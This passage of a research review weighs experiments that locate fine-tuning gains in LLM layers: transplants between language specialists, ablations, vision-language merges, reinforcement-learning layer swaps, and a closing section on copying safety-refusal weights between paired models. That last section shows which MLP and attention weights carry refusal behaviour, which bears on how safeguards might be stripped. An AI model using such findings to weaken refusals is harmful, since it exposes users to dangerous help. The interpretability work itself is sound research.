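This differs slightly from the usual recovery fraction because the comparison model is not the donor. The donor, the English specialist, scored 74.27 on the French tests, lower than the hybrid, so the usual fraction would be 125%.

The table shows the results for all five languages. The last column gives the result of the same formula for AIME, a high-school math competition and the hardest math test among the five benchmarks.

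| Language | Specialist | Hybrid | Comparison model | Gap closed | Gap closed on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.36 | 74.74 | 75.04 | 89% | 48% |
| German | 72.59 | 75.15 | 75.67 | 83% | 50% |
| Spanish | 72.41 | 74.80 | 74.32 | 125% | 46% |
| Chinese | 70.80 | 71.62 | 73.89 | 27% | 25% |
| Swahili | 66.98 | 69.09 | 70.52 | 60% | 22% |

Lasbordes and colleagues chose the window using French, so German, Spanish and Swahili are fair tests of it. The English specialist scored only 37.96 on the Swahili tests, yet its middle layers improved a Swahili model that scored 66.98. The specialist's poor Swahili must therefore come largely from its other layers, and its middle layers can evidently use the output of the Swahili model's early layers.

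The averages overstate how complete the transplant was. In French, the hybrid beat the comparison model on grade-school math, 97.4% to 94.5%, and on code. These higher scores offset a shortfall on AIME, where the transplant closed about half the gap in the three European languages and a quarter or less in Chinese and Swahili. Whatever helps with the hardest problems is apparently not all in those ten layers, or it doesn't work fully with the recipient's other layers. In a smaller French test on a different model, SmolLM3-3B, the transplant closed 74% of the gap on average but 18% on AIME.

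Some of the difficulty also seems to come from understanding the question. When the Swahili specialist received the questions in English but still reasoned in Swahili, its average rose by 5.45 points, more than twice the gain from the transplant. For the three European specialists, the rise was only about 1.4 points.

The first of two controls tested whether the improvement depended on which specialist supplied the layers. Lasbordes and colleagues copied the same ten layers into the French specialist from the Chinese or German specialist instead of the English one. The French specialist scored 72.34 with the Chinese layers and 72.12 with the German layers, no better than the 72.36 it had scored without a transplant. The improvement therefore depended on using the English specialist and did not come simply from mixing two separately trained models, which might average out some of their errors.

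This control also complicates the idea of a common reasoning core, which Lasbordes and colleagues infer from the agreement between the updates. The German middle layers presumably contain that core too, but they added nothing. The French specialist must already have had the core, so the gain must come from how the English layers differ.

English training may differ because it builds on the language the model knew best from pretraining. Data quality could also explain the difference, since the English text was the original, while the other five versions were machine-translated in chunks of about 2,000 tokens. Training an English specialist on text translated into French and back would help separate these explanations.

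The second control checked the language of the reasoning. Nearly all of the hybrid's reasoning stayed in French when the transplanted window ended at or before layer 22, but the reasoning switched to English when the window extended further. The later layers therefore strongly influence which language the model writes in, even when the question and all the early layers are French.

The boundary came earlier for Chinese. Transplanting layers 13 to 22 made about 60% of the Chinese model's reasoning revert to English partway through, so Lasbordes and colleagues stopped at layer 20, which fixed the problem. The shorter transplant may be one reason Chinese gained so little. Layers 21 and 22 could be replaced safely in the other four languages but not in Chinese, which suggests that the layers that improve reasoning and the layers that set the language are not cleanly separate.

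### English predictions in the middle layers

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had found a possible reason why English layers fit so well into the middle of a French model. They studied activations with the logit lens, a method that reads a prediction from an intermediate layer. A transformer normally makes its prediction only after the last layer, by multiplying the residual stream vector by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Since the vector has the same length at every layer, a researcher can apply that matrix early and see which token the model would predict if it stopped there.

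Wendler and colleagues applied the lens to Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. In one task, the model saw four words with their Chinese translations and then had to translate a fifth, such as the French "fleur". The researchers chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English so they could track the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and the English "flower" at each layer.

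In the largest model, which has 80 layers, neither word had noticeable probability in the first 40. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more probable, although neither the question nor the answer was in English. The Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The order was the same in the smaller models and in tests with other languages.

Wendler and colleagues think Llama-2's middle layers represent concepts that are common to many languages and happen to lie closer to English words because English dominated the training. They are cautious about concluding that the model translates everything into English and back. In the middle layers, most of the vector points in directions that have little effect on the predicted token and that the lens cannot detect. The tasks were also very simple, and when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese prediction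 rose at the same time as the English one.

This roughly agrees with the transplant results, but the depths differ. In Qwen3-8B, swapping layers beyond the first 64% of the network changed the language of the reasoning, whereas in the largest Llama-2 the Chinese word overtook the English one only after about 88%. The models differ, and the methods also measure different things. The lens shows the layer at which the right word becomes the leading prediction. Much earlier layers could set the language and encode it in directions that the lens cannot read. A transplant that replaced those layers would then change the language, even though the lens would show the switch only much deeper in the network.

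The lens also cannot show which layers store what a model learned in fine-tuning. It was applied to unmodified models, and their middle layers could produce English predictions no matter which layers math training had changed.

### Layers that matter before and after training

So far, math training seems to store its improvement in the middle layers. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) report a result that seems to agree but answers a different question. They ablated one layer at a time, setting all of its weights to zero, in four versions each of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B: pretrained, instruction-tuned, trained by reinforcement learning, and distilled (trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model's output).

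Removing layer 23 from the Qwen models, or either layer 15 or layer 18 from the Llama models, cut math accuracy by 60 to 80%. On trivia questions, the largest drops were only 10 to 30%. Apart from layers near the two ends of the network, which the models need to produce coherent text, the critical layers were the same in all four versions and were already critical before any of the later training.

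The models' mistakes give some idea of what the layers do. In one problem, the models had to work out how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without layer 23, the pretrained Qwen model still set out the right steps, but it calculated 120 / 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, the Llama model calculated 20 / 8 as 4 instead of 2.5. If these examples are typical, the critical layers may be needed more for arithmetic than for planning a solution.

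Nepal and colleagues conclude that later training strengthens a structure formed in pretraining rather than creating new reasoning layers. That is plausible, but ablation cannot show where the strengthening happened. Suppose a model's math ability is p × (1 + u), where p is 1 if layer 15 works and 0 if it is disabled, and u is an improvement stored in layer 20. Training raises u from 0 to 0.5, so ability goes from 1 to 1.5. Disabling layer 15 reduces ability to 0 both before and after training, even though training didn't change that layer. Reverting layer 15 to its pretrained weights would leave ability at 1.5, showing that the improvement is stored elsewhere.

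Qwen3-8B may be a real example. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed its layers one at a time. Grade-school math scores fell most without layers such as 6, 23 and 35, in the worst cases by more than 50 points. All three lie outside layers 13 to 22, the window that Lasbordes and colleagues needed to copy to improve reasoning in the French hybrid. The comparison is rough, because layer 23 misses the window by one, layer 35 is the last in the network, and Song and colleagues tested the finished Qwen3-8B, not the specialists.

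Song and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B with its distilled version. Removing a single layer from the distilled model could lower its score on grade-school math by 60 points. Replacing one layer's attention output projection, the matrix that writes the attention module's result into the residual stream, with the original Llama's version lowered the score by at most 6. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because replacing one matrix is a much smaller change than removing a layer. But the losses from these replacements were spread over the early and middle layers, and the original Llama improved steadily as more of its matrices were replaced with the distilled model's. This suggests that distillation had spread its improvement over much of the network.

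*Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (2025) goes further, arguing that these same matrices, the attention output projections, are the key component for reasoning. Copying only these projections from a distilled 1.5-billion-weight model into a related math-trained model improved the second model's reasoning. This shows that the projections are enough for some improvement, but not that they are necessary for it. When Bandarkar and Peng reset every attention module and some MLP modules, 82% of the gain from math training remained. Their training was much lighter than distillation from a reasoning model, so both findings could be correct for the models tested.

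In the newest transplant experiments, the critical layers and the useful updates are closer together. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared activations in six pairs of pretrained and reasoning-trained models to find the block of neighboring layers whose relationship to the rest of the network had changed most. They then copied that block from the reasoning-trained model into a related instruction-tuned model. This raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points on one set of math problems and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two years of AIME. Copying blocks of the same size that did not overlap it lowered accuracy. The size of the weight changes did not help locate the block, since its median correlation with the activation measure was −0.014 across twelve comparisons.

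For Llama 3.1 8B, the block was layers 15 to 22, which includes both of the layers that Nepal and colleagues found critical. Reasoning training may therefore improve the layers that math already depended on, but some of the block's advantage came from doing less damage. The Llama hybrid still solved 80% of the problems that the recipient could already solve, compared with 56% for blocks elsewhere. Its accuracy on AIME stayed near zero. When Lee and colleagues used a medical version of Llama as the recipient instead, layers 10 to 17 gave the largest math gain, so the best location also depends somewhat on the recipient.

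Lee and colleagues also copied layers 13 to 18 of the medical model into the instruction-tuned Llama it had been trained from, which raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%. The medical model scored 73.0%, so six of the 32 layers recovered about two-thirds of the gap. But when they restored the same six layers in the medical model to their state before medical training, its accuracy rose slightly, to 73.8%. Those six layers include 15 and 18, which the Llama models cannot do math without. The medical model evidently did not need what medical training had added to the six layers, because its other layers had learned enough to compensate.

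## Seeing and reasoning in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images. To work out a growth rate from a chart, for example, it has to read the numbers and then do the arithmetic. Researchers have swapped, merged or frozen layers to test whether seeing and reasoning depend on different layers, and to find out which layers change when training makes a model better at such questions.

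Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a small projector converts these into visual tokens that a language model can process, and the language model processes them together with the words of the question. The language model is usually a fine-tuned copy of a public model. Other fine-tuned copies of the same public model can therefore act as donors, supplying weights for swapping or merging, even if they have never processed an image.

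### Adding a tenth of a math model

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Reason to Vision*, merged LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model based on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, with text-only math models based on the same Llama. They left the vision encoder and projector unchanged and combined the weights of the language models:

merged = base + 0.9 × (vision-language − base) + 0.1 × (math − base)

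The base terms cancel, so this is the earlier hybrid formula with a mixing weight of 0.1 in every layer. Chen and colleagues picked 0.9 from three candidates by testing them on MathVista, a set of 1,000 questions about images, so the merged model has a slight advantage on that test.

The table shows accuracy in percent for the best donor, a version of the Dart-Math model. MathVerse presents math problems in several formats, from mostly text to entirely inside the image.

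| Test | LLaVA | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista, math questions | 25.4 | 28.9 |
| MathVista, general questions | 51.7 | 48.7 |
| MathVista, all questions | 37.4 | 38.0 |
| MathVerse, mostly text | 25.9 | 30.7 |
| MathVerse, entirely in the image | 16.0 | 17.4 |

The MathVista averages imply about 540 math questions and 460 general ones, so the merged model got about 19 more math questions right and about 14 more general questions wrong. The math gain was statistically significant, but the losses on general questions offset most of it.

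The merge also worked best on a model that was bad at math. The same kind of merge lowered the MathVista math scores of two other vision-language models, Idefics2 from 47.4 to 46.1 and Qwen2-VL from 54.1 to 53.5. Chen and colleagues think these models gained less because their training already included a lot of math text.

The merged LLaVA also wrote longer answers to geometry and algebra questions, at more than 2.5 times their original length. On questions about figures and photographs, the length hardly changed and accuracy fell slightly. Across question types, the gain in accuracy was roughly proportional to the growth in length. The merge may therefore have transferred a tendency to write out the steps, which would have helped LLaVA use the math ability it already had. Prompting the original LLaVA to write equally long answers would help show whether the merge transferred only this tendency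 or also a new ability.

### Replacing one module at a time

To find where the two abilities were stored, Chen and colleagues replaced the weights of a single MLP or attention module, measured the change in accuracy, and repeated this for every layer. They used three kinds of replacement:

- Putting the original Llama's weights into LLaVA reverts what vision-language training changed in that module. General questions suffered most when the module was in an early layer, while accuracy on math questions rose.
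- Putting LLaVA's weights into the merged model reverts what the merge changed. Math questions suffered most when the module was in a later layer.
- Replacing every weight with the constant 1/N, where N is the size of the matrix's first dimension, disables the module. This hurt both kinds of question most in the early and middle layers.

They concluded that perception is mainly in the early layers and math reasoning in the middle and late ones.

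The evidence that perception happens in the early layers is fairly good, since LLaVA depends on what its training added to them. It is less clear that these additions serve only perception, because the general questions also test knowledge. Transplanting LLaVA's early layers into the original Llama would show whether the additions are enough on their own.

The paper is much vaguer about where reasoning happens. Its text attributes reasoning to "the later five or more layers", but the figure caption reports a significant drop "from 5 layer onwards". Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so the last five are 16% of the network, while layer 5 onwards is about 85%, which barely narrows down the location.

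The changes in this test were also tiny. The merge moved LLaVA only a tenth of the way to the math model and added about 19 right answers. If the 64 modules contributed equally, reverting one would lose about 0.3 right answers. A visible drop would mean either that the modules depend on one another, as in the earlier a × b example, or that some answers changed for unrelated reasons.

The constant test is a harsh form of ablation. A matrix whose entries are all equal produces the same number in every position of its output, so the module adds a useless vector to the residual stream instead of adding nothing. In LLaVA, the worst losses were about 25 points on general questions, from a starting score of 51.7, and 10 points on math, from 25.4. These are relative losses of 48% and 39%, so the two abilities did not differ much in sensitivity. This is to be expected if a model has to see a diagram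 before it can solve a problem about it.

After the merge, disabling almost any layer reduced math accuracy more than it had before. Chen and colleagues inferred that merging had spread reasoning ability over all the layers. But the merged model had a higher score to lose, and its longer answers gave it more chances to make a mistake. If disabling a layer adds a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, a 10-step answer avoids one 90% of the time and a 25-step answer only 78%. Longer answers could therefore make every layer look more important to math, even if the merge had improved only a few of them.

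### Swapping thirds of the network

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, by Li, Li and Zhou (2026), examined vision-language models that had learned to reason through their own training rather than by merging in an update from another model. It compared three published training recipes, OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1, which all start from the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-VL. Each recipe uses supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and each team had released the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

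Li, Li and Zhou divided the language model's 28 layers into early (0 to 9), middle (10 to 18) and late (19 to 27) thirds. For each recipe, they then built all six possible hybrids of the two checkpoints by copying whole thirds.

They scored each model on three abilities:

- Vision is the share of general MathVista questions that the model answers correctly with the image but incorrectly when a black square replaces it.
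- Alignment is the share of MathVista math questions that the model answers correctly both with the image and with a written description in its place.
- Reasoning is accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 text-only math problems.

A model's vision score goes down if it gets better at guessing answers without the image, even if it sees just as well. This might explain why reinforcement learning lowered the score in OpenMMReasoner (47 to 42) and ReVisual-R1 (40 to 35), though it raised the score in MMR1 (44 to 50).

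Li, Li and Zhou concluded that reinforcement learning makes its reliable improvements in the middle and late layers, and that these improvements strengthen alignment and reasoning. The table shows how the alignment and reasoning scores changed from the checkpoint before reinforcement learning. Each group of three numbers covers OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1, in that order. The starting scores were 55, 46 and 56 for alignment and 78, 60 and 81 for reasoning.

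| Layers from after reinforcement learning | Change in alignment | Average | Change in reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | +2, +10, 0 | +4.0 | −5, +19, +4 | +6.0 |
| Middle | +3, +6, +4 | +4.3 | +2, −4, +5 | +1.0 |
| Late | +3, +4, +2 | +3.0 | −5, +4, +3 | +0.7 |
| Early and middle | +8, +4, +2 | +4.7 | 0, +4, +3 | +2.3 |
| Early and late | 0, +11, −5 | +2.0 | −5, +12, +7 | +4.7 |
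| Middle and late | +4, +5, +3 | +4.0 | +3, +1, +4 | +2.7 |
| All | +6, +8, +3 | +5.7 | 0, +2, +7 | +3.0 |

The main support for their conclusion is that only the hybrid with the middle and late layers improved both scores in all three recipes. But its gains were small, and the hybrid with the early and middle layers did about as well, averaging slightly more on alignment and slightly less on reasoning. The second hybrid also never scored below the starting checkpoint.

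MMR1's results are the hardest to interpret. Transplanting only its early third raised the reasoning score from 60 to 79, while transplanting the middle and late thirds together raised it by 1 point. The model scored only 62 after full reinforcement learning, so by the usual formula the early layers recovered (79 − 60) / (62 − 60), or 950%, of the improvement. The effects were also far from additive. The early third alone added 19 points and the middle third alone took away 4, but transplanting both added 4 points instead of 15.

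The hybrid scores so far above both of its parents that the jump is hard to explain as the transfer of a skill that reinforcement learning had stored in the early layers. The swap may have changed something else, such as how the model lays out its answers or when it stops. The same doubt applies to smaller gains in the table. In OpenMMReasoner, reinforcement learning did not improve reasoning (78 before and after), so there was no gain to locate, yet swapping the middle and late layers added 3 points.

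The same hybrids can also be treated as fully trained models with some layers reverted to their state before reinforcement learning. Reverting the late third changed reasoning by 0, +2 and −4 points across the three models and alignment by +2, −4 and −1, so the scores did not clearly depend on what reinforcement learning had done to the late layers. Reverting the middle third lowered alignment by 6 points in OpenMMReasoner and 8 in ReVisual-R1, which is better evidence that the middle layers matter, but it raised alignment by 3 in MMR1.

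### What differences the tests can detect

All the vision, alignment and reasoning scores in that study are whole percentages. On a 500-question test, only one possible score in five is a whole percentage, so Li, Li and Zhou must have either rounded the scores or used about 100 questions per ability. If they used fewer questions, more of the differences between scores could be due to chance.

When two models answer the same questions, the uncertainty in the gap between their scores depends on how often one is right and the other wrong. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, compare two merged models on the full 1,000 MathVista questions. Only the first was right on 83 questions and only the second on 40, so the first scored 4.3 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 6.5.

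For small differences, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(D / n)

where n is the number of questions and D is the share on which exactly one model is right. In this example, D is 0.123. The table applies the formula to the two likely test sizes, and also to a higher rate of disagreement, since swapping a third of a network is a bigger change than the one that Ji and colleagues made.

| Share of questions on which exactly one model is right | Margin with 500 questions | Margin with 100 questions |
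|---|---|---|
| 12.3% | ±3.1 points | ±6.9 points |
| 25% | ±4.4 points | ±9.8 points |

The gains of 3 to 5 points for the middle and late layers are near the limit of what the test can detect with 500 questions, and none of them is distinguishable from chance with 100. All five gains of 8 points or more among the hybrids came from ones that included the early layers, and four of the five were in MMR1.

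The agreement across recipes adds little evidence that the small gains are real. If every change were equally likely to be up or down, a given hybrid would have a 1 in 64 chance of improving both scores in all three recipes. With six hybrids, the chance that at least one would do so is about 9%. This calculation treats the scores as independent, but they are not, because every hybrid in a recipe shares the same starting score.

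Grading can add more noise. The study's published code, xirui-li's *Frankenstein-Analysis*, uses a GPT model to grade answers in the swapping test. When Ji and colleagues checked 200 MathVista answers per model, evaluators disagreed on about 3%, which is similar to the differences in question.

### Freezing thirds during reinforcement learning

Li, Li and Zhou then tested whether the middle and late layers were necessary by freezing one third of the layers at a time and training the rest with reinforcement learning. As mentioned earlier in connection with sparse updates, they concluded that freezing the late layers eliminated the gains, but their scores do not support this conclusion.

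| Model | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34 | 21 | 26 | 46.5 | 18.4 | 37.0 |
| All layers trained | 33 | 29 | 34 | 48.1 | 14.1 | 37.8 |
| Early third frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| Middle third frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 46.5 | 15.5 | 35.7 |
| Late third frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 47.9 | 16.8 | 35.0 |

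With the late layers frozen, the reasoning score still rose from 26 to 34, as much as in full training. The alignment score rose by 6 points instead of 8, and the MathVista score by 1.4 instead of 1.6. Freezing the middle layers gave the highest reasoning score and the same alignment score as full training. Reinforcement learning could evidently improve reasoning and alignment whichever third of the network was frozen.

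The benchmark scores also give the conclusion little support. On MathVerse, freezing the late layers removed the gain, but so did freezing the early or middle layers, and the score was lowest with the early layers frozen. On MathVision, a set of competition problems, full training made the model worse. The scores are consistent with a 304-question version of the test, on which the model got 56 answers right before training, 43 after full training, and 64 after training with the early layers frozen. These results slightly favor leaving the early layers alone, as Li, Li and Zhou suggest, but they do not show that the late layers are necessary.

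Freezing the middle layers lowered the vision score from 34 to 25, the largest effect of freezing on any of the three ability scores. Changing the layers on both sides of a fixed middle may have disrupted how the model used the image. But if the test had only 100 questions, both this drop and the 8-point reasoning gain from full training could be due to chance.

The two experiments also used different models. The reasoning score before reinforcement learning was 78 in the OpenMMReasoner swapping test but 26 in the freezing test, although the paper labels both starting points with the same recipe. A smaller model and light training explain most of this gap. According to its model card, AIcell's *Frankenstein-IN*, the starting checkpoint for the freezing runs, is based on the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5-VL, whereas the swapping test used 7-billion-weight models. The training used only 2,000 steps,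 very small batches and answers of at most 2,048 tokens. The freezing test therefore does not directly check the layers that the swapping test picked out.

### Parts smaller than a third

Dividing a model into thirds may be too coarse. In *Can MLLMs Absorb Math Reasoning Abilities from LLMs as Free Lunch?*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) chose individual modules to merge. For each module, they found the direction in which the vision-language weight update had its strongest effect, did the same for the math update, and merged the module only if the two directions were similar enough.

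In LLaVA-1.5, an older vision-language model, this procedure mostly selected MLP modules in layers 17 to 31, plus a few modules in layers 3 and 4. The selected modules held less than 10% of the weights. The original model scored 11.3% on MathVerse. Adding the math update to every layer lowered the score to 9.8%, while adding it only to the selected modules raised it to 13.4%.

That roughly agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding about later layers, but part of the advantage of merging only selected modules came from avoiding damage. When the problem was entirely inside the image, the full merge reduced accuracy from 9.1% to 0.9%, nearly destroying the model's ability to read such problems. Merging fewer modules would probably have done less harm wherever they were in the network. Merging the same number of randomly chosen modules would show how much the selection itself contributed.

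Geometry results also count against the idea that the selected modules contain all the useful reasoning. On MathVista's geometry problems, the full merge raised accuracy from 22.1% to 33.6%, while Hu and colleagues' complete method, which also rescales the math update and adjusts its directions, scored 21.6%. On the whole test, however, their method scored 28.2%, compared with 25.2% for both the original model and the full merge.

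The exact choice of modules did not seem to matter much. When Hu and colleagues varied the similarity threshold for selecting modules from 0.1 to 0.9, the MathVerse score stayed between 14.4% and 15.3%. In a separate comparison on MathVista, selection alone raised the score by only 0.6 points, less than rescaling alone, but adding it to the other two steps raised the score by 1.5 points.

Similarity between the updates is only indirect evidence of where math is stored. Hu and colleagues measured both updates relative to Llama 2, but the math donor was built on Code Llama, a version trained on code, and the vision-language model was built on Vicuna, a version trained for chat. The updates therefore also include the effects of code and chat training, and they could point in similar directions because of something other than math or vision that both models learned.

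Ji and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting the donor's weights just before reinforcement learning from its weights afterward. They then looked for the useful part of this update inside each weight matrix instead of choosing layers. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each mapping one input direction to one output direction. They kept only the largest piece of each matrix's update and scaled it up to the size of the whole update.

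In the text-only donor, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 62.0% to 76.2%. With only the largest piece of each matrix's update, the model scored 75.8%, keeping 97% of the gain. That piece typically made up 18% of the update, measured by squared size.

They then merged the donor into Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer vision-language model, with a mixing weight of 0.05. The table shows MathVista accuracy when they varied only the part that came from reinforcement learning.

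| Part of the reinforcement learning update | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, no merge | 75.0% |
| No update, only the donor's earlier differences | 74.7% |
| Whole update | 76.7% |
| Largest piece of each matrix | 81.0% |
| Random direction of the same size | 74.1% |
| Smallest piece of each matrix | 73.1% |

The random-direction control shows that changing the weights by the same amount is not enough. The result also suggests that a layer is the wrong unit of analysis. The largest pieces came from 252 matrices spread over all 36 layers, so an update can span the whole depth of a network and still be concentrated in a few directions inside each layer. *FRISM* (2026), which describes another merging method, similarly argues that vision and reasoning can occupy different directions within a single layer. If so, copying whole layers transfers both together, and several groups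 of layers could each produce part of the improvement. That would fit the swapping experiments better than a boundary between early and late layers would.

The improvement did not depend on longer answers either. On MathVista, the original Qwen3-VL used an average of 460 tokens, the merge with the whole update used 575, and the more accurate merge with only the largest pieces of the update used 430. The link that Chen and colleagues found between length and accuracy may be specific to models like LLaVA, which seldom wrote out their reasoning beforehand.

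### Signals from the image

Activation experiments show more clearly where these models use visual information. Li, Li and Zhou made pairs of images that differed in one respect, such as the word shown or the number of objects. While the model processed one image, they replaced its visual tokens at a single layer with those from the other image and recorded how often the answer changed. The published code makes this replacement in the model's stored attention data, so it changes the image information available to later tokens at that layer.

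Swapping visual tokens affected object recognition most in the early layers. It affected reading text, counting and locating objects in the early and middle layers. Swaps in the late layers had less effect, presumably because the model had already moved the relevant information to the positions of the question and answer.

This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that LLaVA's early layers matter most for general questions. However, replacing visual tokens shows which layers use the image, while reverting weights shows where vision-language training made changes that the model depends on. These layers may differ, because a layer could use the image through attention weights learned entirely from text.

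Li, Li and Zhou used another method to locate reasoning, since no particular set of tokens contains it. They skipped one layer at a time and tested the model on text-only math. The last third of the layers mattered most, and it includes layer 23, which Nepal and colleagues found critical in the text-only Qwen 2.5 7B. But they limited each answer to 128 tokens, which is too short for many worked solutions. They also tested the model before its reasoning training, so the results don't show where reinforcement learning improved it.

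The most consistent effect of reinforcement learning was on attention. In all three recipes, reasoning tokens attended more to the image after training, mostly in the middle and late layers. Li, Li and Zhou treat this as a sign that the later layers had learned to connect reasoning with visual input. That may be right, but changes to earlier layers could have produced the same increase by altering the input to later ones. Measuring attention in the hybrids would show which third has to come from the later checkpoint for the increase to appear.

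This result is also in some tension with the visual token swaps. The original model took little information from the image in its late layers, so attending to the image more in those layers might not affect its answers. Repeating the swaps after reinforcement learning would show whether the late layers had started to use the image or were only attending to it more.

In *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025) amplified the outputs of two groups of attention heads without changing any weights. They labeled a head as a perception head if it was in an early enough layer and attended strongly to the image, and as a reasoning head if it was in a late enough layer and attended almost entirely to text. They typically amplified perception heads by 16% and reasoning heads by 30%. This division assumes that perception comes before reasoning,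 but they tested more than 150 combinations of the two layer cutoffs to see which worked best.

The best boundaries depended on the task. Ocean-R1, a 7-billion-weight reasoning model, did best on a mainly visual test when reasoning heads could start as early as layers 2 to 5. On MathVision, it did best when they could start around layer 10. Starting near layer 24 also worked well, while boundaries between layers 10 and 17 generally did badly. Lu and colleagues interpret this middle region as mixing perception and reasoning. In their final settings, they counted layers up to 7 as perception and layers from 3 onward as reasoning, so the two ranges overlapped.

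Even after this sorting, the two groups of heads did not act independently. In R1-Onevision, another reasoning model, amplifying only the perception heads changed the MathVision score from 33.5% to 33.9%, and amplifying only the reasoning heads lowered it to 29.6%. Amplifying both raised it to 39.1%, a gain that tests of either group alone would have missed.

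## Refusal of harmful requests

Most chat models refuse some harmful requests, such as those for help building a weapon. They learn to do this mainly through safety training. Later fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken this behavior, which has led researchers to suspect that safety training changes only a small part of the network. A model can also learn to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, a problem researchers call over-refusal.

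### Copying refusals into another model

To find the layers that store refusal, Zong and colleagues copied weights from safety-trained models into matched models without that training. In the first pair, the recipient is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 28 layers. The donor, RealSafe-R1-7B, is the same model after training on about 15,000 safety examples. The second pair is two 32-layer Llama models.

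They tested the hybrids on prompts that the donor refused and the recipient answered, keeping up to 30 from each of three sets of harmful prompts (TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench). For the Qwen-based pair, they later collected 100 more in the same way. The donor therefore refuses 100% of these prompts and the recipient 0%, so a hybrid's refusal rate is also its recovery fraction. They filtered harmless prompts similarly, keeping those that the donor wrongly refused. They checked every answer by hand and counted only explicit refusals.

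The table shows the results for the Qwen-based pair on the two larger sets.

| Weights copied from the donor | Refusals of 100 harmful prompts | Refusals of 100 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP matrices | 61 | 33 |
| All attention matrices | 8 | 2 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| First, middle or last five layers | 8 each | 0 each |
| MLP matrices of layers 8 to 11 | 13 | 1 |

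Layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) were the best of the seven four-layer MLP blocks. To see how the blocks combine, Zong and colleagues ran a greedy search, starting with the recipient and adding at each step whichever remaining block produced the most refusals. Refusals peaked at 64 with six blocks and fell to 61 with all seven.

They concluded that refusal is mainly in the MLP weights and is concentrated around layers 8 to 11. The claim about layers is much weaker than the claim about MLP weights, which may mostly reflect how large MLP modules are.

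### Comparing equal numbers of weights

Each layer of the Qwen-based models has 203.7 million weights in its MLP matrices and 29.4 million in its attention matrices, a ratio of 6.9. The MLP hybrid refused 7.6 times as many harmful prompts as the attention hybrid, which is close to what we would expect from the difference in size alone.

The single-block results allow a fairer comparison because the MLP matrices of four layers contain almost as many weights (815 million) as the attention matrices of all 28 layers (822 million). On the 100 harmful prompts, the MLP blocks averaged between 7 and 9 refusals, and the attention matrices produced 8. The smaller tests, with 30 prompts each, gave similar results.

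| Test | All attention matrices | Average MLP block | Best MLP block | All MLP matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 5 | 3.6 | 7 | 19 |
| SGXSTest | 2 | 2.4 | 3 | 17 |
| AdvBench | 10 | 6.7 | 10 | 27 |

Per weight, the attention matrices transferred about as much refusal as the MLP matrices. The same seems to be true of the Llama pair. All the attention matrices in that pair are together about as large as two MLP blocks, and they produced 5, 0 and 0 refusals on the three tests, compared with 4, 1 and 2 for the best two blocks from the greedy search.

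Most of the refusals came with the MLP weights, so the original claim is correct about totals, but it doesn't show that MLP modules are especially suited to storing refusal. A better test would also account for how much safety training changed each matrix, since two groups of equal size may have changed by different amounts.

The attention weights also matter more than their 8 refusals suggest. The MLP hybrid lacked only the donor's attention matrices and a few other parts, such as the embeddings, yet 39 of the 100 refusals did not transfer. Some of the donor's refusals therefore seem to need both the attention and MLP updates, as in the earlier a × b example.

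### How special are layers 8 to 11?

The greedy search picked layers 8 to 11 first in all six combinations of model pair and test. The evidence is weaker than this consistency suggests, because in the 30-prompt tests the block never beat the next best by more than one refusal, and twice it only tied for first.

| Model pair and test | Refusals from layers 8 to 11 | Refusals from the best other block |
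|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TwinPrompt | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen, SGXSTest | 3 | 3 (four blocks) |
| Qwen, AdvBench | 10 | 9 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 2 | 1 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 0 (all blocks) |
| Llama, AdvBench | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen, 100 prompts | 13 | 11 |

Zong and colleagues broke ties by counting other safe answers, such as harmless advice that avoids the request. For the Llama pair on SGXSTest, that count alone decided the winner.

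Differences of one or two refusals could easily be due to chance. The models generated text partly at random, so the same model could refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Zong and colleagues ran their Qwen hybrids on 30 harmless prompts from another set, OR-Bench, adding the blocks in three different orders. With all seven blocks added, the three hybrids were identical, but they refused 3, 3 and 6 prompts.

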